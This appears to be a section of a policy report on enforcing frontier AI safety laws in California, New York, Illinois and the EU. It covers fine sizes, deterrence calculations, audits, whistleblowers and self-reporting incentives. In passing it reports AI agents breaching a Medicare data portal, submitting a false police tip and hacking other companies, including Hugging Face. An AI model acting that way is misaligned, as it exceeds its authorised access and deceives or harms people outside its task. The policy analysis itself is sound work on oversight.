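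The federal government has chosen to rely on voluntary promises. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump that covers internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes the result as continued self-regulation. Reuters reported in December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and that minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027. No fine enforces either deadline. However, California can penalise misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, which might include a false claim to have met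 these promises.

### Ten minutes of revenue

OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (December 2026). At that rate, a $1 million fine equals about ten and a half minutes of revenue. For a company that only just qualifies as large, with revenue of $500 million, it equals about 17 hours.

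At $50 billion of turnover, the European maximum is $1.5 billion, or 11 days of revenue. A fast-growing company would face a lower ceiling, because the law uses the previous year's figure. If its turnover had been $20 billion the year before, the most it could pay would be $600 million. The percentage is also lower than under some other European laws. The ceiling is 4% for breaches of data protection law and 6% for breaches of the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms, a comparison that appears in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

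Deterrence depends on how these sums compare with the gain from a violation. Suppose a developer's framework requires a three-week test before release, and the new model will raise annual revenue of $50 billion by 5%. Each week of earlier release then adds about $48 million in revenue. If half of that is profit, skipping the test gains the company about $72 million. The table applies the same break-even calculation used for export fines.

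| Maximum fine | Revenue needed to pay it | Chance of punishment needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million (first violation in any of the three states) | 10.5 minutes | Cannot deter |
| $3 million (later violation in New York or Illinois) | 32 minutes | Cannot deter |
| $600 million (EU, on turnover of $20 billion) | 4.4 days | 12% |
| $1.5 billion (EU, on turnover of $50 billion) | 11 days | 4.8% |

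California would have to prove 72 separate violations to take back the $72 million, and New York would need 25. SB 53 does not say how to count violations, so an attorney general might argue that one skipped test produced three: a breach of the framework, an incomplete risk summary and a misleading statement. The fines would still total only $3 million. Unlike BIS fines, the state fines do not rise with the developer's earnings from the breach.

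The assumed gain could be too high or too low. If customers who have to wait three weeks simply buy later, the developer loses little by testing. If a rival is about to release a comparable model, three weeks could decide which company wins large contracts, and the gain could be several times higher. Developers also have their own reasons to test, whether or not the law requires it, because a model that embarrasses its customers costs its maker money. This incentive is weakest when the tests are for rare disasters, because most of the harm would fall on other people.

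Even the richest developer could not pay for the damage from a large enough disaster. A company with $50 billion of revenue could probably cover $1 billion of damage, but not a pandemic. Governments therefore cannot rely on suing after the event, and need to penalize developers for taking the risk. Under Polinsky and Shavell's rule, the fine should equal the expected harm divided by the chance of punishment. If skipping a test adds a 1% chance of a $1 billion accident, the expected harm is $10 million. With a 10% chance of punishment, the fine should be $100 million, which is a hundred times the Californian maximum but well below the European one.

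Developers can also avoid a test lawfully, because the state laws let them change their frameworks if they publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. A company in a hurry could remove the three-week test from its framework, release the model, and publish its reasons a few weeks later. Heavier fines for breaking a framework would also give companies more reason to write vague ones, since a vague promise is hard to break. To limit this, New York's law requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California's requires them only to describe how they approach it.

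### Which breaches outsiders can see

A fine of $1 million is enough to enforce some of these duties, because breaking them gains the company almost nothing and anyone can see the breach. For example, publishing a framework costs a large developer little, and if the framework is missing from its website, any journalist or rival can point this out the same day.

| Breach | Who can see it without the company's help |
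|---|---|
| No published framework, or no transparency report with a new model | Anyone |
| No disclosure statement, the registration that New York and Illinois require | The state, and in Illinois anyone who checks the published list |
| No audit report in Illinois | Anyone |
| No regular summary of internal risks, or no reply to a European request for information | The regulator |
| A misleading statement about risk | Staff and auditors, who can compare it with internal evidence |
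| A skipped test or weak protection against theft | Staff, and later an auditor |
| An unreported incident | Staff, and sometimes the victim |

A breach in the first four rows will almost certainly be discovered. In the last three rows, the company or its staff normally know first, and the regulator is in much the same position as BIS looking for a diverted server. Unlike a paper mill, which has to report its discharges every month, an AI developer that skips a test produces no number that would reveal the breach. It can still publish a report that looks complete, and readers would notice the missing test only if they knew what it should have been.

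Outsiders can go months without learning of an AI incident, as happened twice in 2026. In June an autonomous OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026). In July Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam and learned its source about two months later, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). They called the delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable".

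Neither delay shows that a company broke any of these laws. New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, and California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Three of its four categories require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model, death or injury after a developer loses control of one, or harm from a catastrophe. The fourth covers a model that, outside a test designed to provoke this, deceives its developer to get around its controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The published facts of the Medicare and Philadelphia cases include no death or injury. California's legislators added the requirement of actual harm by amendment, according to their analysis of the bill.

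The Philadelphia case also shows that a victim may hold the evidence without understanding it. The police had the false tip in their system and took it for ordinary spam. Anthropic could connect it to Claude, but only after somebody looked. The reporting deadlines start when a developer knows enough. California's 15 days run from the discovery of an incident, and the 72 hours in New York and Illinois run from when the company has facts that support a reasonable belief. A company that monitors its agents poorly will therefore discover less and have less to report. Export law addresses this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge. The state laws instead rely on the developer's framework, which must describe how the company identifies incidents, so a developer that stopped looking might be violating its own framework.

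### The first European inquiries

No regulator appears to have fined a frontier developer under any of these laws yet. The Commission is closest to doing so. Its AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, has sent more than 30 providers requests for information about security and copyright. Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices* describes the requests as a first under the AI Act.

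In October the AI Office began looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other companies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) presents this as the first test of the EU AI Act. The Commission then sent both companies questions, while civil society groups pressed European leaders to back full enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). By 6 December the Commission was assessing the replies and could open formal investigations that month (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The incidents include an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers.

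A fine is still some way off. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its defence, and the Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Act may not even cover the conduct. Constantin (2026) reports in ‘AI must remain under human direction’ that lawyers dispute how far it reaches. They are likely to argue over whether rules written for models on the market also apply to testing and internal use, which is when the incidents that Anthropic disclosed took place. If the Commission lost this argument in court, developers would learn that the largest fine anyone can impose on them does not cover some of the riskiest uses of their models.

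The AI Office prefers to start with regular "technical compliance dialogues" with developers. The Commission calls these its first tool of choice and says it may use its formal powers if they are not sufficient. It can then demand information, evaluate a model, require changes, impose a fine, or ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. This sequence closely follows Braithwaite's responsive regulation. The dialogues also give the regulator the steady contact with companies that BIS lacks.

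Withdrawing a model could cost a developer more than the fine. If a developer earned a fifth of its $50 billion annual revenue in Europe, losing that business for 55 days would cost it $1.5 billion in revenue, as much as the maximum fine. The loss would be smaller if customers could fall back on an older model. None of the three state laws gives a regulator a comparable power. New York and Illinois forbid large developers to operate without a disclosure statement, but the statement mainly records who owns the company and whom to contact. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets the penalty for operating without one at $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which a company with $50 billion of annual revenue takes in within four minutes.

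### Making an example of one developer

A penalty against one firm is more likely to deter others among frontier developers than among chip sellers. Every other developer would hear of it within hours and see that it could be penalised for the same conduct. Skilled staff who learned that a rival had skipped its tests could ask whether their own employer had done the same, and leave if they disliked the answer. OSHA's press releases seem to have been effective because workers had bargaining power, and AI researchers have a lot of it.

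A small fine might therefore deter more than its size suggests, because exposure also damages a company's reputation. Suppose exposure would cost a developer $500 million in contracts with banks, hospitals and governments that want a reliable supplier. With a $1 million fine, skipping a test to gain $72 million is no longer worthwhile once the chance of exposure exceeds about 14.4%. Raising the fine to $10 million, as California's legislators first proposed, lowers that threshold only to about 14.1%. When the damage to a company's reputation costs so much more than the fine, the state can deter more by making exposure more likely than by raising the fine.

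Nobody knows whether exposure would cost a developer close to $500 million. Super Micro reported no loss of business after prosecutors charged its co-founder, and customers who depend on an AI model may also stay with its developer. They might also take a fine worth ten minutes of revenue as a sign that the violation was trivial.

The usual economic argument for very large penalties is also weaker for frontier AI developers. BIS needs record fines to deter companies that its agents will never visit, but when a law covers only a handful of companies, the regulator can visit all of them. If a thorough audit cost $2 million a year, auditing ten developers would cost $20 million, about a sixth of what BIS has for enforcement in 2026, and the developers would pay for the audits.

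### Auditors, informants and incident reports

Illinois's audits come closest to a regular inspection. From 2028, each large developer must hire an independent auditor to check whether it follows its framework and the related publication rules. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require it to read them on site and may restrict note-taking. The developer must then publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days. The audit should reveal a skipped test, although up to a year late. It might not reveal an unreported incident, because it covers the section of the law on frameworks, and incident reporting falls under a separate section. The auditor would examine the company's procedure for identifying incidents but might not search for incidents the procedure missed.

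The developer chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor with few possible clients has a strong incentive to keep each one. Illinois bars developers and auditors from holding financial interests in each other and bars payment that depends on the audit's result, but a developer unhappy with the result can still hire another auditor the next year. The law fines developers that fail to commission an audit but sets no fine for auditors that do a careless one. If gatekeeper liability makes sense for server makers, it also makes sense for auditors, who have a reputation and future business to protect.

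Competent auditors may also be scarce. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, an earlier draft of SB 53 required audits but delayed them until 2030 to let the auditing industry grow. The final law does not require audits. Auditors are expected to be ready by 2028 in Illinois and by the end of 2026 under the White House accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a large loophole in the accord and asks who will audit the auditors. She runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but anyone can claim to be an AI auditor while no standard exists.

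Employees are likely to be the first to know about hidden breaches. California protects those who report a serious danger or a violation of the law to the attorney general, to federal authorities or to senior colleagues with power to act. If an employee sues over retaliation and shows that the report contributed to it, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and share its contents with their directors every quarter. But the special protection covers only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. An engineer on another team who found a skipped test would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, and legislators removed contractors from the bill.

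SB 53 offers informants no reward, and even a 20% share of a $1 million fine would be $200,000, which would hardly make up for a damaged career at a leading AI company. The same share of the European maximum would be $300 million. Large fines could therefore help with detection if lawmakers used them to pay informants, as with the smugglers' warehouse workers.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

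Most chip diversion passes through a lawful seller, and some AI development similarly depends on a cloud company that rents out computing power. A draft of California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, would have used this dependence by requiring operators of large computing clusters to assess customers who rented enough power to train a covered model. Operators that failed to do so would have faced civil penalties, according to a summary by the California Legislature.

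A cloud company would be good at noticing covered training runs, because a customer cannot hide its use of 30,000 chips for 39 days from the company that supplies the electricity. Checks by cloud companies could identify a new developer that had not registered, or a foreign one that did not know about the rules. The state could also require cloud companies to cut off a developer that ignored a court judgment, so that refusing to pay even a small fine could lead to a large commercial loss.

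But a cloud company cannot tell from its machines whether a customer tested a model properly, so it would do little about the hidden breaches in the table. Many of the biggest developers also own data centres, so Google, for example, would be its own gatekeeper. Other cloud companies hold shares in the developers they supply or depend on them for much of their growth, which gives them a stronger motive to ignore violations than a server maker has with an unknown buyer in Malaysia. A rule that made cloud companies search their customers' data for violations would also worry businesses that store confidential information with them.

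### Objections to punishing developers

The most practical objection is that penalties can punish companies for being honest. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026), and Anthropic had published an account of its own. Those are the two companies now answering the Commission's questions. A rival that said nothing when its agents did the same things has received less attention.

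Suppose a developer discovers an incident that makes its safety measures look inadequate. If it reports the incident, it expects a 20% chance of a $100 million European fine, an expected cost of $20 million. If it stays silent, it expects a 10% chance that somebody finds out, in which case it would certainly pay $150 million in Europe and $1 million in California. The expected cost of silence is $15.1 million, so a company that cared only about money would hide the incident. If the European Commission promised to halve the fine for companies that report themselves, the expected cost of reporting would fall to $10 million, less than the expected cost of silence.

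BIS publishes a penalty discount for companies that report their own violations, but none of the AI laws promises one. Article 101 of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to weigh the gravity and duration of a breach and any commitments under a code of practice, but does not mention self-reporting. The three state laws specify only that the fine depends on severity. Regulators could publish a leniency policy with very little effort, and could do so before the first case. The policy should reward prompt reports of events that the law does not require anyone to report, because the narrow definition of a critical incident leaves out most of what regulators would want to know.

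The states try to encourage reports by keeping them confidential. Incident reports are exempt from public records laws, and the public will see only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Confidentiality makes it easier for a company to report an incident, but it also removes the damage to its reputation that makes a small fine a deterrent. The anonymity may also fail, since the summaries cover so few companies that readers will often be able to guess which one is being described.

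A second difficulty is that one prosecution among so few companies can look like favouritism or revenge. When OFAC fines a bank, dozens of comparable banks have already paid penalties, but when an attorney general sues one of six developers, people will ask why the other five were not sued. The attorney general is also an elected politician in all three states. A European fine on an American developer could also turn into a trade dispute, as the American order against ZTE did. Regulators can reduce suspicion by asking every company the same questions on the same schedule, as the AI Office did with its first requests, and by publishing their reasons when they decide not to act. Starting with a case over an obvious breach, such as a missing report, would leave less room for accusations of bias than starting with a disputed judgement about safety.

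Governments may also need the companies too much to punish them. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal agency and a developer, or where federal law overrides it. So a developer that works for the government has some hope of escaping the law, and all developers have a reason to lobby for a weaker federal rule that would replace the state ones. If the Commission ordered a company to withdraw a leading model, European businesses that use the model would suffer, and developers know this. The Commission can make the threat more believable by keeping it narrow, as New York's financial regulator did with BNP's dollar business. It could restrict a single model, or one risky use of it, until the company had completed the missing test.
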